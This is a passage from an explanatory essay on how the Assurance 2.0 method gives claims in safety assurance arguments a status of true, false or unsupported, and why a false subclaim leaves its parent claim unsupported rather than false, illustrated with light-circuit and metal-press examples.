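# Three-valued assessment of assurance arguments: why a false subclaim does not make its parent claim false

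## How an assurance argument is built and how its claims get a status

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has some critical property, usually safety or security. The people who build an aircraft's flight software or a reactor's protection system write one to satisfy themselves that the system is fit for use, and evaluators read it before deciding whether the system may go into service. The argument starts from evidence, such as test reports and design reviews, and proceeds through linked claims to a single top claim, such as "the system is safe". ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, an international standard, lists similar contents: a top-level claim, systematic argumentation, and the supporting evidence and assumptions. It sets no requirements for their quality, so a case can comply with the standard and still contain a bad argument.

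Engineers need an argument because testing cannot provide enough evidence by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the figures for commercial aircraft, where a critical failure should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. To show this through testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Instead, they can combine a feasible amount of testing with good reasons for thinking that the software has few or no serious faults to begin with. They set out those reasons in the assurance case.

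Suppose a failed test shows that one of the lower claims is false. Robin Bloomfield, of the safety firm Adelard, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, address this case in a method they call Assurance 2.0. Under their method, the claim above, "the system is safe", becomes "unsupported", a status distinct from "false", because the argument has lost one of its supports and nobody can yet say whether the system is safe. This answer depends on what the link between a claim and the claims below it means, and on what "true" and "false" mean for a claim in an unfinished argument.

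### The parts of an argument

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses a small example in which an electrician has just installed an electric light and someone wants assurance that it works. The top claim, "the light is OK", has three claims below it: the bulb is OK, the switch is OK, and the wiring is OK. These four claims form most of one argument block, which is a single step of the argument. The claim at the top of a block is its parent claim, and the claims beneath it are its subclaims. Here the subclaims must all hold, so an "and" joins them.

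To complete the block, someone must also establish that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all the parts that matter. If a fuse mattered too, three true subclaims would not be enough to support the parent claim. In Assurance 2.0, this kind of claim is called a sideclaim and appears at the side of the diagram. It states the condition under which the subclaims suffice for the parent.

Each subclaim, like the sideclaim, can be the parent claim of another block, and so on down to the evidence. The argument forms a tree (strictly a graph, since two blocks may share a claim). Every block also includes a prose justification of why its parent claim follows from the claims or evidence below it.

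In traditional assurance cases, an argument step could take any form. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) analysed the structure of real cases and derived a set of standard blocks from them. Assurance 2.0 permits only five kinds of block. *CLARISSA* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues), a paper on the method's software tools, describes all five.

A concretion block replaces a loose claim with a more precise one. For example, the claim that some software "is correct" might rest on the claim that it satisfies DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software. A substitution block moves from a claim about one property or object to a similar claim about another, such as from "the tests achieved MC/DC coverage" (a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program) to "the code contains no unreachable parts". A decomposition block,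 used in the light example, divides a claim over components, hazards, periods of time or some other list. A calculation block computes the value of one property from the values of others. For example, an engineer can calculate the average time a database takes to return an item using the chance that the item is in fast memory and the time needed to fetch it when it is not.

The fifth kind, evidence incorporation, is at the bottom of the tree and ties a claim to something outside the argument, such as a file of test results. The claim directly above the evidence states what somebody measured, for example "the tests achieved MC/DC coverage". A substitution block above it supports a claim about what the measurement means, such as "there is no unreachable code". Bloomfield and Rushby call the first the measured claim and the second the useful claim, and the difference between them is important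 when a test fails.

### Why the steps should be deductive

Premises can support a conclusion deductively, meaning that their truth guarantees it, or inductively, meaning that their truth only makes it more believable. Many assurance cases do not specify which kind of support is meant. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that in GSN, a widely used notation for drawing such arguments, experts must judge whether the lower claims support the upper one jointly or as alternatives.

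In Assurance 2.0, the interior steps of an argument, meaning the four kinds of block that join claims to claims, should be deductive wherever possible. Bloomfield and Rushby reason that if the subclaims strongly suggest the parent claim but do not guarantee it, then either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. For example, an author might show that the system copes with each hazard on a list and conclude that the system is safe. That argument covers only the hazards that someone thought of. It also needs a sideclaim establishing that the list is complete and that the author has considered the hazards in combination as well as individually. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) write that every inductive step contains an unnamed doubt, which authors should remove or at least write down.

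Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, relax this demanding standard slightly for early drafts, which they accept will contain inductive steps. For such a step they suggest a placeholder sideclaim, "something missing here", which would make the step deductive if anyone could establish it. No evidence supports the placeholder, so the gap in the argument stays visible.

The philosopher Trudy Govier also objected to this style of reasoning in principle. She named it "natural language deductivism" as a criticism, arguing that everyday arguments do not work like proofs and that treating them as if they did misrepresents them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this for debate and informal argument in general, but they adopt the label anyway because they hold that an assurance case is a special kind of argument that ought to meet the higher standard. They do not promise certainty, since the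 premises of an assurance case are only reasonable or plausible, and so is its conclusion. Deductive steps ensure that no further doubt enters between the premises and the conclusion.

Two terms from logic, valid and sound, describe how well an argument meets the standard. An argument is valid when its blocks fit together completely, with every branch ending in evidence or another permitted stopping point. Validity concerns only form, and software can check it. An argument is sound when it is valid and people have also judged each block to be well justified. Suppose the only evidence for the light's sideclaim is a scribbled note from the electrician that reads "can't think of anything else". The argument may be valid, since it has evidence where the form requires it, but few assessors would call it sound. Assurance 2.0 requires a justification so strong that no credible new information would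 change the verdict.

### Implication and equivalence

A deductive block has a sideclaim W, subclaims that are joined by "and" to form S, and a parent claim C. The sideclaim is the condition under which the subclaims suffice for the parent claim, so the block has the form W → (S → C). This is equivalent to (W and S) → C, so logically the sideclaim is one more premise. If A stands for all the premises together, including the sideclaim, every interior block has the form A → C.

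The arrow in A → C is material implication, which means "not-A or C". It differs from the equivalence A ↔ C, which holds exactly when A and C are both true or both false.

| A (all premises) | C (parent claim) | A → C | A ↔ C |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | true |

The implication is false in only one row, where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The written justification of a block has to rule out this combination. When A is false, the implication holds whatever C is.

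The two columns differ only in the row where A is false and C is true, and much of the disagreement over failed tests is about this row. Suppose full MC/DC coverage of a program guarantees that it has no unreachable code. If the testers run out of time and stop halfway, the premise is false, but the program may still have no unreachable code. A false premise with a true conclusion is consistent with an implication but not with an equivalence.

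### Recording doubts

Arguments of this kind attract objections, and Assurance 2.0 records them in the diagram as nodes called defeaters. There are two sorts.

An exploratory defeater records a doubt about a claim, a block or a piece of evidence in the argument. Its own claim can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here", and it need not be the negation of what it challenges. In the light example, Bloomfield and colleagues attach one to the sideclaim, objecting that the list of cases is incomplete because a bulb, a switch or a wire that is OK today may soon fail.

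An exact defeater is a node whose claim negates the claim it points to, so it works as a "not" inside the argument. For example, someone could point the defeater "the light is not OK" at the claim "the light is OK" and then try to refute the defeater.

### Three statuses, starting from the leaves

Assessing an argument means giving each claim one of three statuses. A claim is "true" if the argument so far establishes it, "false" if the argument establishes its negation, and "unsupported" if the argument establishes neither. Assessment starts at the leaves of the tree, where the argument stops, and works upward. Bloomfield and colleagues set the starting statuses as follows.

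| Leaf | Status |
|---|---|
| A claim that nobody has developed yet | unsupported |
| An assumption that the authors have marked and justified as one | true |
| A residual risk: a defeater that the authors have left standing and justified as tolerable | false |
| A reference to a separate subcase | the status of that subcase's top claim, or unsupported if it has none |
| Evidence that is present | the measured claim above it is true |
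| Evidence that is absent | the measured claim above it is unsupported |

A defeater accepted as a residual risk counts as false. Suppose designers build a system to withstand any two faults, and a critic asks what happens if three occur. The designers reply that three faults are so unlikely that they will accept the risk. The critic's defeater then no longer counts against the main argument, although nobody has shown that three faults will never occur. "False" here records a decision, much as "true" does for an assumption, and both decisions depend on their written justification.

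Evidence needs more care, because the table covers only its presence. Suppose that somebody tests the switch in the light circuit, and it fails. The test report exists, so the measured claim, "we tested the switch and recorded these results", is true. The trouble appears one step higher, at the useful claim that the switch is OK. There an assessor has to weigh the evidence E against the claim C, and one tool that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend is a measure devised by the statistician I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing in the Second World War:

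log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not-C) ]

The top line is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom line is the probability if it is false. If, for illustration, a good switch would produce this result in 1% of tests and a bad one in 90%, the ratio is 0.01/0.9 and its base-ten logarithm is about −1.95. A strongly negative value like this marks the result as counter-evidence, meaning evidence that contradicts the claim it was meant to support. The useful claim then becomes false, provided that the measured claim and any sideclaims are true. A strongly positive value would have made the useful claim true.

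Values near zero leave the claim unsupported. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in their 2020 paper, a claim about a test oracle, which is the means by which testers decide whether a result is correct. The evidence is that the oracle performed well on the previous version of the system. But the requirements have changed slightly since then, and the old results are no evidence of how the oracle performs on the changed ones, so Bloomfield and Rushby score the evidence at zero. Assessors do not need to calculate a value. They can ask how surprising the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how surprising if it were false. The boundary between "near zero" and "strongly negative" is therefore a matter of judgement, and assessors must also use judgement in marginal cases to decide whether a disappointing test makes a claim false or only unsupported.

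The statuses pass upward from the leaves through the interior blocks. If every premise of a block is true, the parent claim is true. If some premise is unsupported and the rest are true, the parent claim is unsupported. A false premise also leaves the parent claim unsupported, though critics of the method have reason to contest this rule.

### Why "unsupported" is needed

An assessor with only "true" and "false" would have no suitable status for many claims in an incomplete argument. Early in a project, nobody has examined most of the claims, so it would be reckless to mark them true, but marking them false would assert that the system has defects nobody has found. The same problem arises late in a project whenever a reviewer raises a doubt that no one has yet answered. Bloomfield and colleagues expect most of a young argument to be unsupported, with some areas marked "true" that grow as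 the work proceeds. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that they at first used only "true" and "unsupported", and added "false" when they began to deal with arguments meant to refute something.

In Assurance 2.0 a claim is a statement about the system and its surroundings, and it is true or false whether or not anyone has checked. For example, the switch in the wall either works or does not. "Unsupported" describes how far the argument has got, rather than a third state of the world. Bloomfield and colleagues compare it to "unproved" in logic programming, in which the computer derives conclusions from stated facts and rules. Such a program may fail to prove either a statement or its negation. This is not a contradiction, because both failures reflect only the information the program has.

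A claim's status can therefore change while the system stays the same. If a missing test report is found, "the switch is OK" goes from unsupported to true. The status also doesn't measure how likely the claim is. The owner of the light may have switched it on every evening for a month and have no real doubt about it, but "the light is OK" is still unsupported if nobody has written down why the wiring is sound.

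## The case for stopping falsity at every deductive step

In Assurance 2.0, each of the four kinds of interior block is an implication from the sideclaim and subclaims to the parent claim. Bloomfield and colleagues use the same rule for all four, marking the parent claim true if all these premises are true and unsupported otherwise. The parent claim is therefore marked unsupported whether one test report is missing or tests have shown five subclaims to be false.

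Stopping falsity at every deductive step can look too lenient. Suppose a company argues that the controller of a metal press is safe because its software has no faults. The sideclaim is that the controller could injure someone only through a software fault. Then a tester finds a bug that can start the press while an operator's hands are inside it. The subclaim "the software has no faults" is now false, and it can seem that "the controller is safe" should be marked false too.

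But the press also has a hardware interlock, a switch that cuts the power whenever the guard is open. The argument leaves it out because its writers thought the software was good enough without it. If the interlock prevents every injury that the bug could cause, the controller is still safe, and an assessor who marked the claim false would be wrong.

### Why a false premise does not make the parent claim false

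Bloomfield and colleagues give two reasons for their rule. The first is that anyone who concludes that a parent claim is false because a premise is false commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The fallacy is to reason from "if A then C" and "not A" to "not C", where A is the antecedent. Stone (2012), in *Denying the Antecedent*, quotes an example from a logic textbook: if Carl embezzled the college funds, he is guilty of a felony; he did not embezzle them; therefore, he is not guilty of a felony. The conclusion does not follow, because Carl may have committed another felony, such as selling drugs.

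The interlock plays the same part in the press example as the drugs do in Carl's. The table below lists the possible situations, assuming that the sideclaim is true and that any software fault would injure someone if the interlock did not work. A stands for "the software has no faults" and C for "the controller is safe".

| Software has no faults (A) | Interlock works | Controller is safe (C) | A → C |
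|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true |

The implication holds in all four rows, so the block is good. A is false in the last two rows, while C is true in the third and false in the fourth. An assessor who knows only that the block is good and its premise is false cannot tell which of these two rows describes the press, so "unsupported" is the strongest verdict that is correct in both. A stronger verdict would require further information, such as a test of the interlock, which would amount to a new argument about the controller.

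Bloomfield and colleagues allow for one exception in principle, where the subclaims are equivalent to the parent claim and do not merely entail it.

### Why a false premise does not make the parent claim true either

The other reason guards against the opposite mistake. Since A → C means "not-A or C", an interior block with the sideclaim W and the subclaims S₁ to Sₙ comes out as one long "or":

C ∨ ¬W ∨ ¬S₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Sₙ

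Here ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", so the statement holds if at least one of the terms joined by ∨ is true. If S₁ is false, ¬S₁ is true and the statement holds whether or not C is true, so the block places no constraint on C.

Logicians call an implication of this sort vacuously true. Its truth is no credit to the people who wrote the block, since "if the software has no faults, the press can fly" is also true once somebody finds a bug. Godden and Zenker (2015), in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents*, list this among the "paradoxes of implication" and repeat a well-known example. On the material reading of "if", anyone who denies that the Republicans will win must accept that if they win, income tax will double.

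Bloomfield and colleagues call this the "false implies everything" problem. It is easy to confuse with the similarly named principle that everything follows from a contradiction. Someone who accepts a contradiction accepts both A and not-A. From A it follows that "A or C" is true, whatever C may be. Since not-A rules out A, C must be true. A contradictory case could therefore be used to prove both that the press is safe and that it is dangerous.

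A false subclaim does not have this effect, because the assessor who accepts not-A gives up A. The implication A → C is still true, but C cannot be derived from it without A. The argument for the press has lost a premise but is still consistent. It would become inconsistent if it kept "the software has no faults" as an assumption in one branch after a test had refuted it in another. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise tolerate some gaps in an assurance case but no contradictions.

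The rule does not depend on reading "if" as material implication. Some philosophers deny that the ordinary word has that meaning, and Godden and Zenker review the main alternatives. On one, a conditional with a false antecedent has no truth value, and the philosopher W. V. Quine held that it is then as if nobody had asserted it. On another, which Robert Stalnaker proposed, a conditional's truth depends on what happens in the situations where its antecedent is true that are most like the actual one. On either reading, the falsity of A does not settle whether C is true, so it gives an engineer no reason to mark the parent claim true or false.

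### The premises can be false while the parent claim is open

Three-valued logic might seem to favour a different rule. The American logician Stephen Kleene devised tables for "and", "or" and "not" with a third value for statements whose truth is undetermined. In his "strong" table for "and", a single false member makes the whole conjunction false, even if the other members are undetermined, because nothing discovered about them later could make it true. If the software has a bug and nobody has yet checked the sideclaim, the premises of the press argument, taken together, are false.

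This is the right value for the premises. It would be a mistake, though, to copy it to the parent claim.

| Premises of the block | All the premises together (strong Kleene "and") | Parent claim (Assurance 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| all true | true | true |
| some unsupported, none false | unsupported | unsupported |
| at least one false | false | unsupported |

The last two columns differ only in the bottom row. "The controller is safe" is a statement about the press, and it does not mean the same as "the software has no faults, and only a software fault could cause injury". Those premises are one way of reaching the conclusion, and there may be others.

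The same holds for a rarer kind of block that joins its subclaims by "or". Bloomfield and colleagues describe a generic argument that a light bulb will last because it is an LED or because its label promises 10,000 hours. If neither is true, Kleene's "or" makes the combined premise false. The claim that the bulb will last is only unsupported, since a non-LED bulb without that label may still last for years.

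The rule discards some information, because failed tests and missing tests give the parent claim the same status. A reader who wants to know which occurred must look at the subclaims.

### How falsity enters an argument

If a false premise in an interior block always leaves the parent claim unsupported rather than false, then a verdict of "false" must have another source. Bloomfield and colleagues name two such sources, counter-evidence and defeaters. Counter-evidence enters at the bottom of the tree, where assessors can weigh it with I. J. Good's measure, log [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)]. Here C is the claim that the evidence E bears on.

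In the press example that claim is "the software has no faults". Suppose the evidence is that the press failed to stop in one run of a test. This might happen in 2% of runs even with perfect software, because the test equipment sometimes misreads the result, and in 50% of runs with faulty software. The ratio is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and its base-ten logarithm is about −1.4. If the assessor counts this as strongly negative, the software claim becomes false. The block above it then makes "the controller is safe" unsupported, and a higher claim such as "the factory is safe" is also unsupported, so only the claim that the evidence contradicts is false.

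The block directly above the test result is the only interior block that can produce "false". It can do so because its premise is true, since somebody ran the test and the press failed to stop. The assessor uses that true premise to establish the negation of the software claim, without denying an antecedent.

The difference shows in the translation that Bloomfield and colleagues give for s(CASP), a logic programming system. Each rule in such a program has a head and a body, and the program establishes the head once it has established everything in the body. For strongly negative evidence, the head is the negation of the claim, and the body contains the measured result and any sideclaims. An ordinary interior block has just one rule, whose head is the parent claim. No rule has the negation of the parent claim as its head, so the program cannot derive that negation from false subclaims. In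 May 2024 the graphical tool for Assurance 2.0 did not yet support this kind of reasoning.

A strongly negative measure does not always justify the word "false". Bloomfield and Rushby show that Good's measure is the logarithm of the odds on the claim after the evidence divided by the odds before it. It therefore measures how much the evidence changes the assessor's confidence, not how confident the assessor is afterward. Suppose the assessor was 99% confident in the software before the test, or odds of 99 to 1. The failed run multiplies the odds by 0.04, which leaves them at about 4 to 1, or 80%, so the assessor would be marking a claim false while believing that it is probably true.

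Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the reverse case, in which a medical test never misses a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 10% chance of having it, even though the result is strong evidence of the disease.

The remedy for the press is to repeat the test. If the press fails three times in a row and the misreadings are independent, the odds fall from 99 to 1 in favour to about 158 to 1 against. If the press fails every time in a way that correct software could not produce, P(E | C) is close to zero and the measure has no lower limit, so the starting level of confidence hardly matters.

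An assessor also cannot always tell at first sight whether a result supports a claim or counts against it. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a puzzle of Good's about the claim that all ravens are black. It compares two possible worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. The first also has 100 black ravens and no others, while the second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Someone picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so Good's measure is about −1, and the black raven counts against the claim that all ravens are black. The example is artificial, but a passed test also counts against a claim if a pass is more likely when the claim is false.

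### Why a confirmed doubt leaves a claim unsupported

A claim can also become unsupported because of an exploratory defeater, a node that records somebody's doubt. A defeater that points to a claim affects that claim, and one that points to a step or a piece of evidence affects the claim directly above. If the defeater's own claim is false, Bloomfield and colleagues treat the argument as though nobody had raised the doubt. If the defeater is true or unsupported, they treat the affected claim as unsupported, even if everything else in the argument supports it.

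Suppose a reviewer objects to the software evidence because the people who wrote the program also wrote its tests, and a check confirms that they did. The tests are then weaker evidence than they seemed, and the software claim is unsupported, however many tests the software passed. Marking the claim false would be wrong, because the reviewer has not found a bug, and programmers who test their own work sometimes produce good software.

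For this reason, a confirmed defeater has the same effect on the affected claim as an uninvestigated one. The developers, however, must finish investigating an open doubt, whereas once a doubt is confirmed they must revise the argument, and perhaps the press, unless they can justify accepting it as a residual risk.

The philosopher John Pollock introduced the idea of a defeater and distinguished two kinds. As Bloomfield and Rushby summarise them, an undercutting defeater challenges a step in an argument, and a rebutting defeater challenges a claim. The reviewer's complaint about the tests is an undercutting defeater. A report that the press had crushed someone's hand would be a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the controller is dangerous. The rule for exploratory defeaters gives both the same effect, which is right for the complaint about the tests but too weak for the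 accident report. A reviewer who can show that a claim is false should therefore enter the finding as counter-evidence or as an exact defeater, which does pass on a "false".

### What a false parent claim shows about its premises

We can validly infer falsity down an argument, from a claim to its premises, but not up from a premise to the claim. "If A then C" and "not C" together imply that A is false, an inference called modus tollens. If the electrician's new light does not come on, then "the light is OK" is false, and so is at least one of the premises beneath it.

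If C is false, the long "or" given above implies that at least one premise is false, but it does not identify which. The light argument has four premises: the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and these are all the parts that matter. There are fifteen ways for at least one of the four to be false. All four could also be true and the block itself bad, because its authors misjudged what the premises guarantee. An assessor can pass "false" down to a particular claim only if the block is good and has a single premise.

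Assurance 2.0 has no rule for passing statuses downward. Bloomfield and colleagues consider such a rule for doubt, but not for falsity. Their example is a concretion block, which replaces a loose claim with a precise one, near the top of an argument. If the block defines "safe" as "does not injure the operator" and someone objects that visitors also walk past the press, everything beneath the definition may support the wrong claim. There is a case for marking the whole subtree as doubtful. Bloomfield and colleagues decline to do so because no calculation can determine which parts of an argument need to change, and they conclude that any rule for spreading doubt would be open to dispute.

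Modus tollens raises a similar difficulty. It shows that at least one of several claims is false, and a system that gives each claim its own status cannot record that.

### An earlier version of the rule

Bloomfield and Rushby did not always take this position. The June 2022 edition of their report on confidence briefly discusses arguments meant to refute a claim. They planned to let users mark such an argument as "refutational", which would reverse parts of its interpretation. In such an argument, they wrote, any one subclaim is enough to refute the parent claim. They added that the absence of evidence can also refute a claim, and that they were still exploring how the software should handle these arguments.

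The May 2024 editions contain neither idea. Bloomfield and Rushby instead use three statuses, and they reject the inference that a parent claim is false because a premise is false, which is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Missing evidence now leaves a claim unsupported. The 2022 proposal applied only to arguments that somebody had deliberately marked, so it was never a general rule for assurance cases.

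In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues return to the same kind of argument with a system that has two redundant subsystems. The positive argument is that the system is safe if it is safe when both subsystems are working, when only the first is, and when only the second is. To argue that the system is unsafe, an author might negate both sides, so that a failure in any one of these situations makes the system unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues still allow this step but warn that it is invalid in general and needs its own careful justification, whereas in 2022 marking it "refutational" would have been enough.

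### Withdrawing support without refuting the conclusion

Philosophers who study everyday argument have reached a similar position by different reasoning. They noticed that people often reply to an argument by denying its premise, and that this reply is often reasonable. David Godden and Douglas Walton explained why in 2004 by looking at what the reply achieves in a conversation. If one person argues for C on the basis of A, another may answer that A is false. According to Godden and Walton, as Stone reports them, this answer shows that C cannot be accepted on the basis of A, but not that C is false. Anyone who still believes C has to find another reason for it.

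Godden and Zenker write the fallacious form as a → c, ¬a, therefore ¬c. The legitimate form has the same premises but a weaker conclusion, that c does not follow from them. It returns the burden of proof to the person who asserted c. They also describe the logician John Woods's related account, in which a person gives up the conclusion because its link to the evidence has broken, not because the denial of the premise counts against it. The Assurance 2.0 rule has the same effect on the press argument. The company no longer has an argument that the controller is safe, but it can supply one by adding a branch about the interlock.

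Stone thinks that Godden and Walton are too cautious, and that denying the premise can also give a good, though inconclusive, reason to reject the conclusion. For example, if Carl did not embezzle the funds, he is probably not guilty of a felony, because most people have not committed any other. Probability theory gives Stone some support, because whenever A makes C more probable and A is itself uncertain, not-A makes C less probable. Discovering a bug should therefore lower anyone's confidence in the press.

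But how far confidence should fall depends on how likely the controller is to be safe when its software is faulty. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the software has no faults, and certain that the controller is safe if it has none. If the interlock is good, and the controller would be safe with probability 0.95 even with faulty software, the engineer's confidence that the controller is safe falls from 99.5% to 95% when a bug is found. If the interlock is poor and that probability is 0.2, confidence falls from 92% to 20%. The implication from fault-free software to a safe controller is certain in both cases, so someone who knew only that implication and the existence of the bug could not tell which case applied. With the good interlock, the verdict "unsafe" would be wrong 95% of the time.

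Godden and Zenker make this objection to Stone in general terms. The strength of such a reply depends on how often C is true when A is false, and the conditional contains no information about that. They use the conditional "if something is an orchid, then it is a plant" to show that the value of the inference varies with the things under discussion. Among the flowers at an orchid show, for instance, anything that is not an orchid is still a plant.

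*Denying The Antecedent Probabilized* (2014) adds a distinction between retracting a premise and "subtracting" it, which closely matches the distinction between an unsupported premise and a false one. A speaker who retracts a premise stops asserting it, and the probability of the conclusion returns to what it was before anyone mentioned the premise. A speaker who subtracts a premise agrees that it is false, so working out the effect requires the probability of the conclusion given that the premise is false. A missing test report resembles a retraction, and a failed test resembles a subtraction.

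The paper also defends a way to supply the missing number. It argues that we can reasonably assume someone who offers A in support of C thinks C would be no more likely than not without A, since otherwise they would have had little reason to mention A. This may be a fair assumption in conversation, but it is a poor guide to assurance cases. The press company relied on the software because fault-free software was sufficient for safety, and it did not need to judge how dangerous the press would be if the software had faults.

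There is also a dispute about whether people commit the fallacy at all. Michael Burke argued in 1994 that published writers rarely do. He searched 81 books and numerous articles and found nine real passages that someone had offered as examples. He held that a fair reader should prefer a valid interpretation unless the evidence is against it. One example he discusses is "If capital punishment deterred murder, it would be justified. Since it doesn't, it isn't." Burke thinks the writer is assuming, without stating it, that capital punishment is unjustified if it does not deter murder, which makes the argument valid.

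Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2016), in *Denying the Antecedent*, reply that Burke looked for the fallacy where writers are least likely to commit it, in passages worded so much like the textbook form that the mistake is easy to see. They offer a passage from Bertrand Russell as a real instance. Russell was attacking the argument that we ought to believe in God because we will not behave well otherwise. He objected that many of the worst men in history were believers, and gave Henry VIII as an example. This counts against the argument only if "unbelievers behave badly" implies "believers behave well", which it does not.

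Ordinary conversation makes this mistake easy to make. Godden and Zenker describe a habit that linguists call conditional perfection. Someone who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" will usually infer that they won't be paid if they don't mow it. The speaker probably meant that too, in which case the inference is sound. A reader of the press argument could similarly take "the controller is safe because its software has no faults" to mean that the controller is safe only if its software has no faults.

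Stone points out that Burke's charitable reading does little to improve an argument, because it moves the flaw from the inference to the added premise. A critic can still reply that capital punishment might be justified as retribution. In the press example, the added premise would be that the controller is unsafe if its software has a fault, and the interlock makes that false. Godden and Zenker conclude that people who rely on such a condition should state it. In an assurance case, the condition would then be one more claim for the authors to support with evidence.

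## Equivalence, exact defeaters and arguments by elimination

A false subclaim makes its parent claim false if an author states and supports the condition that the parent claim fails whenever its subclaims fail. The subclaims are then equivalent to the parent claim, which is the only exception Bloomfield and colleagues allow.

The electrician's light can serve as an example. Suppose the light consists of a bulb, a switch and some wiring, and needs all three. It is then OK exactly when the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK. Let W be the sideclaim that the light has just these parts and needs every one of them, let A be the three subclaims joined by "and", and let C be "the light is OK". (In some earlier formulas A included the sideclaim, but here it does not.) The step has the form

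W → (A ↔ C)

An equivalence is a pair of implications, A → C and C → A. The implication C → A amounts to ¬A → ¬C, since both rule out only the case in which C is true and A is false. With W moved in among the premises, the step becomes two separate statements:

W ∧ A → C

W ∧ ¬A → ¬C

The upper statement is an ordinary deductive block. The lower one is the converse condition, which allows an assessor to mark "the light is OK" false once a test has shown that the switch is broken. The assessor reasons from two true premises, W and not-A, to not-C, so this is not a case of denying the antecedent.

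| Sideclaim W | Subclaims A | Parent claim if A only entails C | Parent claim if A is equivalent to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| true | false | unsupported | false |
| false or unsupported | any status | unsupported | unsupported |

As the bottom row shows, an equivalence is of no use without its sideclaim. Suppose the fitting holds a second bulb. Then the light does not need the bulb the electrician checked, so W is false, and the light may work even if that bulb is dead. Or suppose a fuse that nobody listed has blown. W is false again, but this time the light does not work even though the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all good. If nobody has opened the fitting, W is unsupported, and the assessor cannot rule out either situation.

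The fuse undermines only the half of the equivalence that infers a good light from good parts, since a broken switch would still make the light faulty. The extra bulb undermines the other half, which infers a faulty light from a faulty part. An argument that uses only one half can therefore have a narrower sideclaim. It needs "no other part matters" to infer that the parent claim is true from true subclaims, and "the light needs each of these parts" to infer that the parent is false from a false subclaim.

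### How an exact defeater replaces the exception

Clarissa/ASCE, the graphical tool for Assurance 2.0, does not apply this exception. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the tool does not interpret the wording of claims, and an equivalence looks the same as a one-way entailment in the diagram.

The tool does let authors record part of a claim's meaning. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes how they enter each claim's object, property and environment. In the paper's example, the top claim is that the software of ArduCopter, an open-source drone, is fit for purpose in the drone's intended environment. An add-on then turns each step of the argument into a rule for the logic programming system s(CASP). Under one such rule, the software is fit for purpose if it has three "overarching properties" (intent,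 correctness and innocuity) and a sideclaim about using them to show compliance also holds. The rule doesn't determine whether software without those properties would be unfit. Authors can add rules about meaning by hand, for example that nothing is both safe and hazardous, but writing them requires knowledge of the subject.

The add-on also exports the negation of the top claim as a question for s(CASP). Murugesan and colleagues use negative questions to find out why a proof failed, rather than to find false claims. In one illustration, the explanation is that nothing in the case establishes that the drone's software is innocuous, which does not prove that the software does harm. The system distinguishes a missing proof from a proof of the opposite by using two kinds of negation. One holds whenever a statement has no proof, and the other requires a proof that the opposite is true.

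When a step really is an equivalence, Bloomfield and colleagues tell people writing the argument to change it and use an exact defeater, which is a node whose claim negates the claim it points to. The rule for exact defeaters has three lines.

| Claim in the exact defeater | Claim it points to |
|---|---|
| false | true |
| true | false |
| unsupported | unsupported |

The tool cannot tell whether one English sentence negates another, so the author has to select an option declaring that the defeater negates the claim. The claim under attack should have no argument beneath it. If it has one, the tool ignores that argument while the exact defeater is present. Authors can also use an exact defeater to explore a possibility. For example, they can assume that the switch is faulty and place the exact defeater "the switch is faulty" above that assumption. This makes "the switch is OK" false, and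 they can see what happens to the rest of the case.

With an exact defeater D, the author thus vouches for the equivalence C ↔ ¬D. The translation into s(CASP) therefore has two rules, one for truth and one for falsity, whereas an ordinary block has a single rule.

### The converse condition still needs a justification

An exact defeater reverses the status of a claim, but it does not help to establish the claim inside it. In the metal press example, the company called the controller safe because its software had no faults. An author who wants a software fault to make "the controller is safe" false can point the exact defeater "the controller is unsafe" at that claim and support the defeater with the subclaim "the software has a fault". The new block has the form ¬A → ¬C, which is the converse condition. Its written justification has to explain why any software fault would make the controller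 unsafe, but the press's hardware interlock defeats that justification.

The change does make the condition explicit. A reader of the original argument might have assumed it without saying so, but now it has its own block, where a reviewer can attach a doubt.

The exact defeater also has a drawback that Bloomfield and colleagues do not mention. If the software turns out to have no faults, "the software has a fault" is false, and a false premise leaves its parent claim, "the controller is unsafe", unsupported. The exact defeater passes this status on, so "the controller is safe" is unsupported as well. The company's original argument would have made it true, but the tool ignores that argument while the exact defeater is in place. An author with a genuine equivalence can therefore pass either truth or falsity upward at that point in the diagram, but not both.

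### Why negative arguments join their subclaims by "or"

The converse condition also matters when a system S has two redundant subsystems, A and B, either of which is enough to keep S safe. The argument for "S is safe" has to cover both the case in which A works and the case in which B works, because nobody knows in advance which subsystem will be working when it matters. It also has to cover the case in which both work, because they might interfere with each other. Joining two subclaims with "or" is therefore not enough, since the author could then complete the argument by examining only the case in which A works.

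A good argument therefore covers three situations and joins them by "and". If Aok means that S is safe when only A is working, Bok that it is safe when only B is working, and ABok that it is safe when both are, the argument is

Aok ∧ Bok ∧ ABok → Sok

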